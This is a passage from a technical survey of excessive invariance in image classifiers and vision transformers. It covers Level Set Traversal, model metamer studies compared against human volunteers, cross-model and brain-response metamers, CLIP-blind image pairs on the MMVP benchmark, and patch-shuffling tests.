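Removing the gradient direction barely slows the walk, because an image has 150,528 directions of change and the method gives up only one at each step. If each step moved straight towards the target by 1% of the remaining distance, that distance would shrink by a factor of 2.7 every 100 steps. In a test on 500 images with ResNet-50, the average root-mean-square difference from the target, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200, 0.019 after 300 and 0.008 after 400. It therefore shrank by factors of 2.7, 2.7 and 2.4.

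The correction matters more. Without it, the final difference was 0.093 instead of 0.008, presumably because confidence fell and the walks stopped early. A correction a tenth of the usual size reduced the difference to 0.007. Running 400 steps on a batch of 100 images took 102 seconds on one graphics card.

### Results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

The main experiment used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources and paired each with five randomly chosen targets from other classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the small ViT DeiT-S. The adversarially trained versions had learned from images altered by up to 4 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel.

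They measured similarity to the target with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in another trained network. Lower values mean the images are more alike. They also measured the confidence in the source's class at points on the straight line from the source to each final image, and at 66 points spread over each triangle formed by the source and two final images.

| Model | LPIPS distance to target | Confidence for source | Mean confidence on straight lines | Mean confidence over triangles |
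|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary DeiT-S, the root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets was about 3 brightness levels out of 255. The model was more confident on the straight lines than on the source photographs, which is possible because the correction keeps raising its confidence. The ViT was therefore confidently wrong about images that closely resembled photographs from other classes. The evidence for this resemblance is numerical measures and example pictures, not judgements by volunteers.

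The triangles show how much of the space between the lines the classifier assigns to the source's class. The ordinary ResNet-50's confidence fell from 0.96 on the lines to 0.56 over the triangles, which means it assigned much of that space to other classes. DeiT-S was more invariant by this measure, with confidence no more than 0.3 below the source's at 73% of the points, compared with 54% for ResNet-50.

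### Mixed effects of adversarial training

Adversarial training made the targets harder to reach. For DeiT-S, the LPIPS distance rose from 0.024 to 0.219, and the final images contained visible traces of the source. They still looked much more like the target than the source, so the training reduced the excessive invariance but did not remove it.

The result for ResNet-50 differs over the triangles, where adversarial training raised the model's mean confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 even though its confidence in the source photographs fell. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training worsens excessive invariance over these regions.

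Part of this increase could arise because a walk that stops further from its target gives a triangle that covers less of the space near other classes. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the mean over triangles was 0.91 after 100 steps and 0.56 after 400. But this can't explain the whole difference. The ordinary model scored only 0.70 over triangles when its walks were still 0.052 from their targets, which is further than the 0.029 at which the adversarially trained model's walks ended.

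The DeiT-S results are less clear. Adversarial training lowered the mean confidence over triangles from 0.68 to 0.59, but also lowered the confidence for the source from 0.85 to 0.76. The share of points no more than 0.1 below the source's confidence fell from 67% to 43%, while the share no more than 0.3 below it rose from 73% to 76%. The conclusion about ResNet-50 therefore applies to DeiT-S only with qualification.

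On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained convolutional networks behaved like the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Their LPIPS distances were 0.074 to 0.090, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary network. But at more than 99% of the triangle points, their confidence was no more than 0.1 below their confidence on the source image, compared with 81% of points for the ordinary network. They were less confident on the source images than the ordinary network was, which makes this threshold easier to meet.

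### The star-like structure

A set is star-like if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other member stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues found such lines from each source image to its final images, and described them as the limbs of a star. They suggested there may be as many limbs as there are images in all the other classes.

The final images lie close to the ends of these limbs, and confidence drops quickly when a line is extended slightly beyond its final image. The sampled lines don't show that the whole high-confidence region is star-like, since that would require a high-confidence straight line to every image in it. A line with high mean confidence could also have a brief drop somewhere along it.

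If the star-like structure is as widespread as it appears, training a network to separate one pair of classes would remove only a few of the limbs. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore expect excessive invariance to be hard to correct.

The endpoints resemble the results of an ordinary targeted attack, which could slightly alter a photograph of a terrier until ResNet-50 classifies it as a goose. Level Set Traversal also ends at an image that looks like a terrier and gets the label "goose", but it starts from the photograph of the goose.

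The difference appears along the straight line back to the real goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence in the goose's class along such lines for 1,000 pairs of images. For the targeted attacks, the median confidence was high at both ends but fell to almost zero in between. For Level Set Traversal, it stayed close to 1 along the whole line.

This doesn't prove that the attacked terrier and the real goose are in separate regions, because a curved path could still connect them. For example, a² + b² falls from 1 to 0 halfway along the straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), but stays at 1 along a half-circle between those points. The attacked image and the result of Level Set Traversal may also both be very close to the same terrier photograph, so a short link between them might complete a path to the goose, but the experiment didn't test for such a link.

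Benfenati and Marta raise a different objection, which is that straight lines leave the set of photographs if that set is curved within the space of all images. The two ends of a horseshoe, for example, are close together in a straight line but far apart along the metal. The halfway point between an image of a goose and an image of something resembling a terrier is indeed a blend that no camera would produce. But SiMEC has the same problem, because nothing keeps its random steps among natural photographs.

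### One confidence value or a whole embedding

The confidence in one class is a single number computed from the embedding. This number can stay the same along a path while the embedding changes a lot, and a different head might then easily distinguish the images at the two ends. Level Set Traversal therefore doesn't show that its source and final images have similar embeddings.

| Method | What it keeps or matches | Where it searches |
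|---|---|---|
| Level Set Traversal | Confidence in one class, which may rise but not fall far | Pixels |
| SiMEC on the digit ViT | All ten outputs | Patch embeddings |
| Embedding matching on ImageBind | All 1,024 numbers, but only at the end of the search | Pixels |

At a single image, the stricter condition seems to remove little freedom. Fixing one confidence value leaves 150,527 dimensions in which the image can change, and fixing 1,024 embedding values leaves 149,504 if the Jacobian has full rank. The difference grows along a path because the directions that would alter the fixed values change from point to point.

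Balasubramanian and colleagues use networks with ReLU activations to explain why the class score can stay constant along long straight lines. Within each linear region of such a network, the gradient of a class score is constant. A line through n regions keeps the score constant if its direction is perpendicular to all n gradients, which leaves at least 150,528 − n dimensions for the direction. Keeping an embedding of 1,024 numbers constant can add 1,024 conditions per region instead of one. The conditions from 147 regions could therefore use up all 150,528 dimensions, and the argument would no longer guarantee that such a line exists.

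ViTs with GELU activations have no linear regions, and their gradients change along a line. Straight lines along which the embedding stays constant should therefore be much rarer than straight lines along which the confidence stays constant, though curved paths of constant embedding may still exist.

Embedding matching has produced images that look like one photograph but have nearly the same embedding as another. It is not yet known whether a path of constant embedding connects such an image to the second photograph. Level Set Traversal could test this if each step avoided all 1,024 directions to which the embedding is sensitive and then corrected any remaining drift across the whole embedding.

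### Work on larger models

Recent work has measured the pullback metric on much larger models, but mostly to find sensitive directions rather than to follow insensitive ones. In *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) studied how changes to the token vectors in the middle of a network affect its output, using DINOv2, CLIP and several models that estimate depth or camera position. For a medium-sized ViT, the full metric would have about 40 billion entries, so they estimated its largest eigenvalues from products of the Jacobian with chosen vectors. About 140 pairs of such products were enough.

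They then calculated the share of total squared sensitivity in the 20 most sensitive directions. It was about 96% for one depth model but only 33.4% for DINOv2's class token. Avoiding those 20 directions would leave two thirds of the class token's squared sensitivity, so a random step in the remaining directions would still change the token about 82% as much as an unrestricted one. A method would have to avoid hundreds of directions to keep DINOv2's embedding constant.

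Some of this work also changes the metric so that it no longer defines equivalence classes. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour through its internal activations, adds a small length to movement in directions that leave the output unchanged. Bond and colleagues do the same in their learned version. Every path then has a positive length, even if the output never changes along it, so equivalent inputs are no longer at distance zero from each other.

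*Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) measured how the metric changes in language models along a straight line between the token embeddings of two prompts that differ in one token. Near the middle of the line, GPT-2-small was about four times as sensitive to movement along it as at the ends, and Qwen3-0.6B about 1.6 times. The points in between don't correspond to any real token, and most of the patch embeddings that SiMEC visits may similarly not correspond to any image.

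Accounting for the change in sensitivity improved the metric's predictions of the output. With the metric from the first prompt alone, the rank correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.40 for both models. Adding up the sensitivity at six points along the line raised it to 0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.91 for GPT-2-small. These lines connect prompts with different outputs, so they aren't walks within a class. But the results show that a Jacobian computed at one input can predict output changes poorly even one token away, so a walk within a class would need to recompute it often. The measurements for Qwen3-0.6B took about five hours of processor time, and Cavanagh and colleagues consider the same calculation infeasible for the largest models.

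Longer walks with regular corrections are already practical when they change the model's weights instead of the image. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes walks of up to 500 steps through the 22 million weights of an ImageNet ViT, with the loss kept below a set limit. The method recomputes its linear approximation at every step, finds flat directions with an iterative solver instead of computing every eigenvector, and takes six or eight corrective steps after each move. A walk through the pixels of a 224 by 224 image would have far fewer variables but would have to keep a whole embedding constant instead of limiting one loss.

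## Metamer studies that compare models with people and with each other

Matching embeddings and following paths show which image changes a model ignores, but not whether people ignore the same changes. Metamer studies test this with volunteers. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that researchers synthesise so that it differs from a reference photograph but has the same representation in the model.

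*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea of metamers to image and audio networks. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test with volunteers.

### What people should recognise

If a model's equivalence classes matched human ones, people would recognise every metamer of a cat photograph as a cat. If nobody can identify one of these metamers, the model treats it as the same as the photograph, but people do not.

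Feather and colleagues ask volunteers to name the object rather than judge whether two images look identical. A person can see that an image of a cat has been mirrored and still call it a cat. A model that has only learned to name objects may ignore the reversal without making a mistake, so requiring the images to look identical would be too strict.

A model that outputs its input pixels unchanged would pass the test, because each photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself. Failing the test can therefore rule out a model as a description of human recognition, but passing can't confirm one.

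### Making a metamer from noise

The search starts from random noise, so that the starting image doesn't favour any kind of object. Each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks like a faintly speckled grey square. Gradient descent then changes the pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the photograph's representation at a chosen layer and A′ is that of the current image. The search runs for 24,000 steps. No step may be longer than 1 at first, and the limit halves after every 3,000 steps.

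When matching a layer that ends in a ReLU, Feather and colleagues treat the ReLU's derivative as 1 for every input. Noise leaves many of the layer's units at zero, where the true gradient vanishes and so can't guide the search.

Gradient descent never matches the representation exactly, so each metamer had to pass two checks:

1. Its match to the photograph had to be better than chance on three measures: two kinds of correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio. The team set the chance levels by comparing one million random pairs of training photographs.
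2. The model had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label out of 16. For networks without a classifier, the team trained one.

The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is −20 log₁₀ of the relative error, which the search minimises, so an error of 1% gives 40 decibels. The first check requires only a match better than chance and sets no fixed tolerance, but the matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1. The remaining differences in match quality didn't predict which metamers people recognised.

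### Ten image models and 16 categories

Volunteers saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern for 0.3 seconds, then chose one of 16 category icons, such as a bear, a boat or a chair. The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each category. Each volunteer saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or one of its metamers. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the experiment, volunteers identified 88.8% of the original photographs, and the online volunteers did about as well or better.

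Feather and colleagues' first experiment had 22 volunteers and five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The second had 21 volunteers and five models trained on larger datasets. Two of these models were ViTs: a CLIP encoder with 32-by-32-pixel patches (ViT-B/32) and a larger model with 16-by-16-pixel patches (ViT-Large/16). Both come from work published in 2021 and 2022.

For all ten models, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers. The models still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

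Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and the volunteers' answers had no detectable pattern, so people weren't consistently seeing some other object. The model gives a photograph and a meaningless pattern nearly the same representation, which does no harm if the model never receives such patterns. In the earlier result, by contrast, the two images with nearly the same embedding were photographs of things people can name, a church and a tench.

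The two ViTs differ in whether the size of their middle layers forces different images to share a representation. After each block, ViT-B/32 holds 50 tokens of 768 numbers, or 38,400 in total. This is far fewer than the 150,528 pixel values, so some different images must match exactly in every token. ViT-Large/16 holds 197 tokens of 1,024 numbers, or 201,728, so its size doesn't force any such match. Its metamers at these layers may match the original image's activations only approximately, differing from the image in directions to which the network is weakly sensitive.

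Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so labels weren't the cause, although some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers. All four learned to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops. Training a network to ignore these alterations evidently doesn't stop it from ignoring others that matter to people.

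Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, made no detectable difference. Feather and colleagues found the same decline in two speech-recognition networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports extreme invariance in networks that process linked data.

### Adversarial training helps, but robustness doesn't explain why

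Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable for all five image models that Feather and colleagues tested. Training with random image alterations of the same size didn't give the same benefit.

Even so, people recognised late metamers less often than photographs. The 16-way task also makes the models look better than they are. Five of the categories are animals, so a volunteer who can tell only that an image shows an animal will still guess correctly about one time in five.

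Across 26 image models, more robust models tended to have more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.73), but this mostly reflected the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two variants of the convolutional network AlexNet also show that robustness alone doesn't determine how recognisable a model's metamers are. One smooths its internal feature maps before shrinking them. The other starts with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and had noise added to their output during training. The two variants were about equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate layers.

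This fits the earlier point that over-sensitivity and excessive invariance are separate failures.

Adversarial training could remove many of the invariances that lead to noise-like images and still make a classifier more uniform around photographs. Its benefit in metamer studies may therefore be compatible with the Level Set Traversal results, where it raised ResNet-50's confidence across the regions between images. Metamer synthesis matches the activations of a whole layer, while Level Set Traversal maintains one class's confidence as it moves towards a second photograph.

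### Invariances peculiar to one model

Feather and colleagues also gave each model's metamers to the other models. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of the image models, the metamers that other models recognised were largely the ones that people recognised too.

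They conclude that many of a network's invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning they come from the particular network rather than the task. If naming objects required a network to treat a photograph and a noise pattern as the same, other networks trained for that task should do so too.

Part of the agreement between people and models comes from layer depth alone. Metamers from early layers closely resemble the original photograph, so nearly all people and models recognise them, while metamers from late layers are hard for both. The failure of late-layer metamers to transfer between networks is therefore better evidence for idiosyncratic invariances than the overall correlation is.

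People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. If researchers could synthesise a metamer for one person's visual system, other people might see only noise, in which case that person would fail the test when judged by them. Nobody can yet run this experiment, because searching for such a metamer requires full access to the visual system's internal responses. *MAME* describes a method that instead explores metamers using feedback from human observers.

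Feather and colleagues reply that a recognition system doesn't need idiosyncratic invariances, because changes to training and architecture substantially reduced them in networks. This is a good argument that these invariances are avoidable, but it doesn't show that human vision avoids them.

They also suggest that the brain may represent an object's identity and its pose along separate directions, rather than merging images of the same object. A later stage could then read the identity and ignore the pose, so recognition would be invariant to pose even though the representation was not.

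### Metamers for several models at once

If metamers are unrecognisable because of invariances specific to each model, an image that matches a photograph for several models at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search cycles repeatedly through the models, taking ten steps to improve the match for each before moving to the next.

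Such an image lies close to the intersection of the models' equivalence classes, which always contains the original photograph and usually many other images. For example, matching four embeddings of 1,024 numbers each imposes 4,096 conditions and leaves at least 146,432 dimensions free. Adding models rules out changes that alter only some of the models' embeddings, but the search can still arrive at an image other than the photograph.

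Lukas and colleagues matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. They measured recognisability as the share of metamers to which other models gave the expected label, and used no human volunteers. The groups gave these results at the late layers:

| Models matched together | Natural appearance | Recognition by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | Yes | High |
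| Three robust convolutional networks | Yes | High |
| Four transformers, including ViT-B and Swin-B | No | Low |
| Robust versions of the four transformers | Yes | Low |

Metamers for a single VGG-19 or a single ViT-B quickly became unrecognisable with depth, so matching several models made a clear difference for the convolutional networks. Averaged over the evaluating models, recognisability was 48% at early layers, 55% at middle layers and 42% at late layers. In most previous experiments, late-layer recognisability was below 20%.

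The team also tried 100 random groups of two to ten models, which could mix architectures and include both robust and ordinary versions. At the middle layers, other models recognised 75% of the metamers on average. This test used only 80 photographs and fewer steps, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 55%.

The lower score at early layers is surprising, because early metamers normally resemble the photograph most closely. Lukas and colleagues note that small changes can lead the evaluating models to misclassify images that people still identify easily. A low score on their measure can therefore mean either that the matched models are too invariant or that the evaluating models are too sensitive.

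This matters most for the robust transformers. Metamers from their late layers looked like precise reconstructions of the photographs, but other models often mislabelled them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that attention across the whole image preserves textures but loses details that convolutional networks need. Slight traces left by the search may also cause the errors.

The choice of evaluating models may also favour convolutional networks. Only eight of the 31 models in the collection are transformers, and most of the rest are convolutional. If networks of one type share invariances, more of the evaluating models are likely to recognise metamers from convolutional groups.

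The experiment gives good evidence that matching several convolutional networks makes metamers transfer better. The evidence that convolutional networks have more human-like invariances than transformers is weaker, because no volunteers judged the images. A test with volunteers could distinguish between the two explanations for the robust transformers.

### Why shared invariance has a direction

One model's metamers may also be metamers for a second model, even though some of the second model's metamers are not metamers for the first. The earlier three-pixel map F(a, b, c) = (a + b, 10c) and a coarser map G(a, b, c) = a + b show how this can happen. F maps the image (6, 4, 1) to (10, 10), and G maps it to 10. Any image with the same output under F also has the same output under G, because F's output includes a + b. But (6, 4, 5) matches the original image only under G, because F maps it to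 (10, 50).

F's metamers therefore transfer perfectly to G, but most of G's don't transfer to F. A single similarity score for the two maps would not show this difference.

Comparing the maps on ordinary photographs could also hide the difference between them. Suppose that in every photograph the third pixel is a tenth of the sum of the first two. F's two outputs are then always equal, and F arranges the photographs exactly as G does. The maps differ only on images that break this pattern, and a metamer search can find such images.

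Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure called STIR in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. For a set of images, the method synthesises a second set that the first model represents in nearly the same way. It then measures how similar the second model's representations of the two sets are. A high score means that the second model shares the first model's invariances on those images. Swapping the models requires a new set of synthesised images and can give a different score.

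### Metamers that preserve predicted brain responses

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured directional transfer on a much larger scale, using 80 pretrained image classifiers from 15 architecture families. These include five ViTs, six Swin Transformers and one MaxViT, which combines attention with convolution.

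The metamers don't preserve the classifiers' embeddings. For each classifier, the team chose one layer, compressed its output to 256 numbers and fitted a linear map from these to brain activity. The activity came from brain scans of eight people looking at photographs, and covered V1, the first visual area in the cortex to process images, and hV4, a later one. The 80 classifiers, eight people and two areas gave 1,280 models that predict brain responses.

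For each target photograph, the team synthesised one image per family, starting from noise, so that all the family's models predicted nearly the same brain response as for the photograph. This produced 9,000 metamers from models fitted to three of the people. The team then tested each metamer with models from every family, fitted to all eight people, using the score

−(mean squared difference between metamer and photograph) / (mean squared difference between two unrelated photographs),

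where the differences are between a model's predicted responses. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and −1 means that the metamer is as far from its target as two unrelated photographs typically are from each other.

The mean score was −0.087 within families and −0.413 across them. Metamers were about 29% as far from their targets as unrelated photographs were within families, and about 64% as far across families. Cross-family metamers therefore preserved part of the response, but much less than within-family metamers did.

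The advantage within families comes largely from the method, because the search used the same classifiers that later evaluated the result. Ono and colleagues acknowledge this and concentrate on differences between families. The pattern of cross-family scores was stable across two halves of the target photographs, with an estimated reliability of 0.977.

Scores between two families also depended on which family generated the metamers and which evaluated them. For one person's hV4 models, metamers from the convolutional VGG family scored about 0.09 above average when other families evaluated them, while other families' metamers scored about 0.09 below average when VGG models evaluated them. MobileNet, another convolutional family, had the opposite pattern, at 0.10 below average as generator and 0.07 above as evaluator. Each family's general tendencies in the two roles accounted for 90.7% of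 the directional differences, measured by their squared size.

Ono and colleagues present the scores for individual families, including the transformers, as colour-coded matrices and not as a list of values. They also grouped families with similar patterns of transfer, using the hV4 models of the same person:

| Family | Grouped with, by average transfer in both directions | Grouped with, by difference between directions |
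|---|---|---|
| ViT and Swin | VGG, SqueezeNet, ConvNeXt, MobileNet, MNASNet, ShuffleNet | AlexNet, ConvNeXt, MNASNet, ShuffleNet |
| MaxViT | AlexNet, Inception | MobileNet, Inception |

ViT and Swin fall in the same group both times, but that group also includes convolutional networks. Sorting the families into convolutional, attention-based and hybrid types agreed with these groups barely better than chance. This counts against a simple divide between transformer and convolutional invariances, at least for predicted responses in hV4. The result doesn't directly contradict Lukas and colleagues, who matched the networks' own layers and measured recognition.

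Because each prediction depends on only 256 numbers from one layer, two images with the same predicted response can have very different embeddings. Matching predictions also don't guarantee that a person's brain would respond the same way to both images. The typical correlation between predicted and measured responses to new photographs ranged across people from 0.29 to 0.48 in V1 and from 0.24 to 0.42 in hV4.

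The pretrained networks still account for much of the pattern. When the team compared metamers with photographs using only the 256 numbers, without the fitted map to brain activity, the pattern of transfer was very similar across people (mean correlation 0.92). The brain data also contributed, because some structure shared across people's models remained after the team adjusted for this pattern.

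Unequal family sizes complicate the comparison. A RegNet metamer had to satisfy 15 classifiers at once and a MaxViT metamer only one, but all searches stopped after 800 steps, so some of the directional differences may reflect search difficulty. The 80 classifiers are also standard models from one software library and don't include recent general-purpose encoders such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2.

### How the starting image and image priors select a metamer

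An equivalence class has many members, but a search returns only one. With the three-pixel map F and the target output (9, 20), the earlier search from (5, 2, 1) ended at (6, 3, 2), the member closest to its start. A search from (0, 8, 0) ends at (0.5, 8.5, 2), which is in the same class. Each result keeps the difference between the first two pixels of its starting point.

In a linear encoder with 1,024 independent outputs, a search changes the image in only 1,024 of its 150,528 dimensions. If the search starts from noise, the other 149,504 dimensions keep their noise. Starting from a photograph of a church would produce something close to the church, as in embedding matching, and starting from the reference photograph would return it unchanged. An unrecognisable metamer therefore doesn't show what a typical member of its class looks like.

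But a search that starts from noise can still produce a recognisable image. Suppose an encoder outputs the average brightness of each square in a 32 by 32 grid. The search would give every square the right brightness and leave only faint speckle within it, and people could recognise many objects from that coarse picture. So when a trained network's metamer looks like pure noise, people can't recognise the object from the features that the search matched.

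A single unrecognisable metamer is also enough to refute the claim that people would recognise all of a model's metamers. Feather and colleagues therefore argue that uneven sampling can't explain the mismatch between models and people, though they accept that it could affect comparisons between models. If the search finds idiosyncratic metamers more easily in one network than in another, the second network will look more human-like than it is.

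An image prior, a preference for images with properties such as smoothness, also changes which member of the equivalence class the search finds. Feather and colleagues added Mahendran and Vedaldi's image-prior penalties to the search for metamers of an ordinary AlexNet. People recognised more of these metamers than of those made without the penalties, but fewer than of those from an adversarially trained AlexNet without penalties.

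The penalties also made the matches worse. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first layer passed the checks, so the team used weaker penalties for early layers. A more recognisable image may so be a less exact metamer, as well as a different member of the equivalence class.

Feather and colleagues usually avoid priors because a prior can make an image look natural when the model's own representation would not. This is the right choice for testing whether the model alone has human-like invariances. A prior is useful for exploring what a natural-looking image with a given representation might contain.

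The typical member of a class also depends on how its members are weighted. If every permitted array of pixels counts equally, the typical member is very noisy, because so many dimensions are free. If images are weighted by how often cameras produce them, it is a photograph. Metamer searches sample neither distribution, so the share of metamers that people recognise doesn't estimate how often a model confuses ordinary photographs.

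## Tests with ordinary photographs and simple transformations

Embedding matching and metamer searches find near-collisions by optimising pixels, and the resulting images may never occur in ordinary use. Researchers have also looked for near-collisions among existing photographs and tested changes that need no optimisation, such as shuffling the pieces of a picture or turning it on its side.

### Photographs that CLIP places close together

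In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for pairs of photographs that look different but have similar CLIP embeddings. They called a pair "CLIP-blind" if the cosine similarity of its embeddings was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a ViT of the same size that learns from images without captions.

For embeddings of length 1, these thresholds correspond to distances below 0.32 in CLIP and above 0.89 in DINOv2. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) describes visibly different photographs with CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99 (distances of 0.28 to 0.14). Embedding matching on ImageBind typically reached a similarity of 0.98, so unaltered photographs can be about as close to each other as optimised images are to their targets. The comparison is rough because encoders may spread photographs out differently.

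Tong and colleagues inspected their pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. They then used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns: orientation, the presence of specific features, state, quantity, relative position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint. Most of these are details within a scene, whereas the optimised near-collisions included a church and a fish.

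The pairs show that near-collisions occur without optimisation, but not how often. ImageNet's training set alone contains about 820 billion possible pairs, and the final benchmark uses 150 selected pairs. The two embeddings in each pair still differ, so a sensitive enough head could tell the images apart. Two photographs also don't show how large an equivalence class is.

### Scores on the benchmark

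The benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), tests vision-language models with 300 questions about the 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Guessing independently between two options for each image would score 25%. A model that treats both images alike gives the same answer twice, so it gets one image right and receives no credit for the pair. A score well below 25% suggests that the model isn't just guessing.

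Volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. Among the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind the volunteers. An early version of LLaVA, an open model that uses CLIP as its image encoder, scored 5.5%.

A second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests CLIP-style models directly. The model has to match two photographs to two short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each visual pattern.

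| Model | Parameters | Orientation | Colour | Average of nine patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.43 billion | 13.3% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5.04 billion | 13.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 0.88 billion | 26.7% | 66.7% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 0.99 billion | 20.0% | 66.7% | 39.3% |

The search selected pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 represents as similar, so that model's low score is partly a result of the selection. The other models' scores are better evidence that the weakness is widespread. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state. But each pair is worth 6.7 percentage points within its pattern, so small differences mean little.

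LLaVA-1.5 and another CLIP-based model, InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the idea that the encoder's weaknesses carry over to the language model, but the correlations were calculated from only nine patterns.

Later work improved on these scores. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the average MMVP-VLM scores of several CLIP encoders. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) used a different scoring method and reports 50.0% on MMVP for LLaMA-3-V, the best result in its comparison. None of these results covers SigLIP 2, DINOv3 or the leading vision-language models of 2026, which may separate many more of the pairs.

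### Missing information or a poor readout?

A head can reliably distinguish two images only if the encoder's outputs for them differ. When a head fails to distinguish them, the outputs may be the same, or the head may not have learned to use the difference.

Li and colleagues tested this with three vision-language models built on the same frozen CLIP encoder. CLIP itself matched 14.0% of the MMVP pairs correctly, while the three models scored 30.7%, 36.0% and 50.0%. The encoder's output therefore contained differences that CLIP's comparison of image and text embeddings did not use.

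The gap was larger on photographs that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0% of the images but got both images right in only 1.9% of the pairs, as one would expect if it treated the two images alike. LLaVA-1.5 got both right in 93.2% of the pairs.

CLIP compares only a projection of the class token with the text, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch vectors. When a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with a lighter method was restricted to the class token, its score on these pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%, so the spatial information was much easier to use in the patch vectors. Li and colleagues also note that Tong and colleagues measured similarity only between class tokens. A CLIP-blind pair may therefore be a near-collision for an image search system but not for a language model that receives the patches.

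A single vector can still hold the relevant detail if the network receives the question before producing the vector. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces one vector from an image and a question. The encoder matched 95.1% of the left-right pairs correctly with the question and none without it. They suggest that the question changes how much weight each image patch receives.

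Separate embeddings don't guarantee correct answers. When Tong and colleagues replaced the CLIP features in LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to only 13.4%, even though they had chosen the image pairs to be far apart in DINOv2. A mixture with 75% DINOv2 features reached 18.7%, but the model became worse at following instructions. Li and colleagues gained about 6 percentage points without changing the encoder, by changing how LLaVA-1.5 generates text so that it relies more on the image.

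Other studies also trace much of the problem to the readout. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) studied six visual tasks on which vision-language models often perform at chance. Simple classifiers attached to the visual representations at each layer of the language model did about as well as the original vision encoder, so they attribute the failures mainly to how the language model uses the visual information. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that highlighting the relevant image regions improved answers from several model families, including Qwen and Gemma, without further training.

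A language model can also make up for weak visual features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reduced the context available in the visual representations of three CLIP-based models and found that the language model largely recovered the lost performance. A correct answer therefore does not always show that the encoder did most of the visual processing.

These results mean that many MMVP failures probably come from a poor readout of the patch vectors. They don't establish how much of the same information the class token retains, because a better head might still extract it from that token.

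### Shuffled, rotated and missing patches

A ViT gets the arrangement of an image's patches from its position encoding. Without it, the class token would be the same for every order of the patches, because attention sums contributions from all tokens regardless of their order. All 196! arrangements of an image with 196 different patches, about 5 × 10^365 images, would share one embedding. Position encoding lets the model distinguish these images, but a trained model may still rely on it very little.

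Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, tested this by cutting photographs into square blocks and shuffling them. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the original photograph's label. For a ViT with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the results were:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
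| Original photographs | 84.1% |
| Shuffled blocks of 32 by 32 pixels | 57.8% |
| Shuffled blocks of 24 by 24 pixels | 32.9% |

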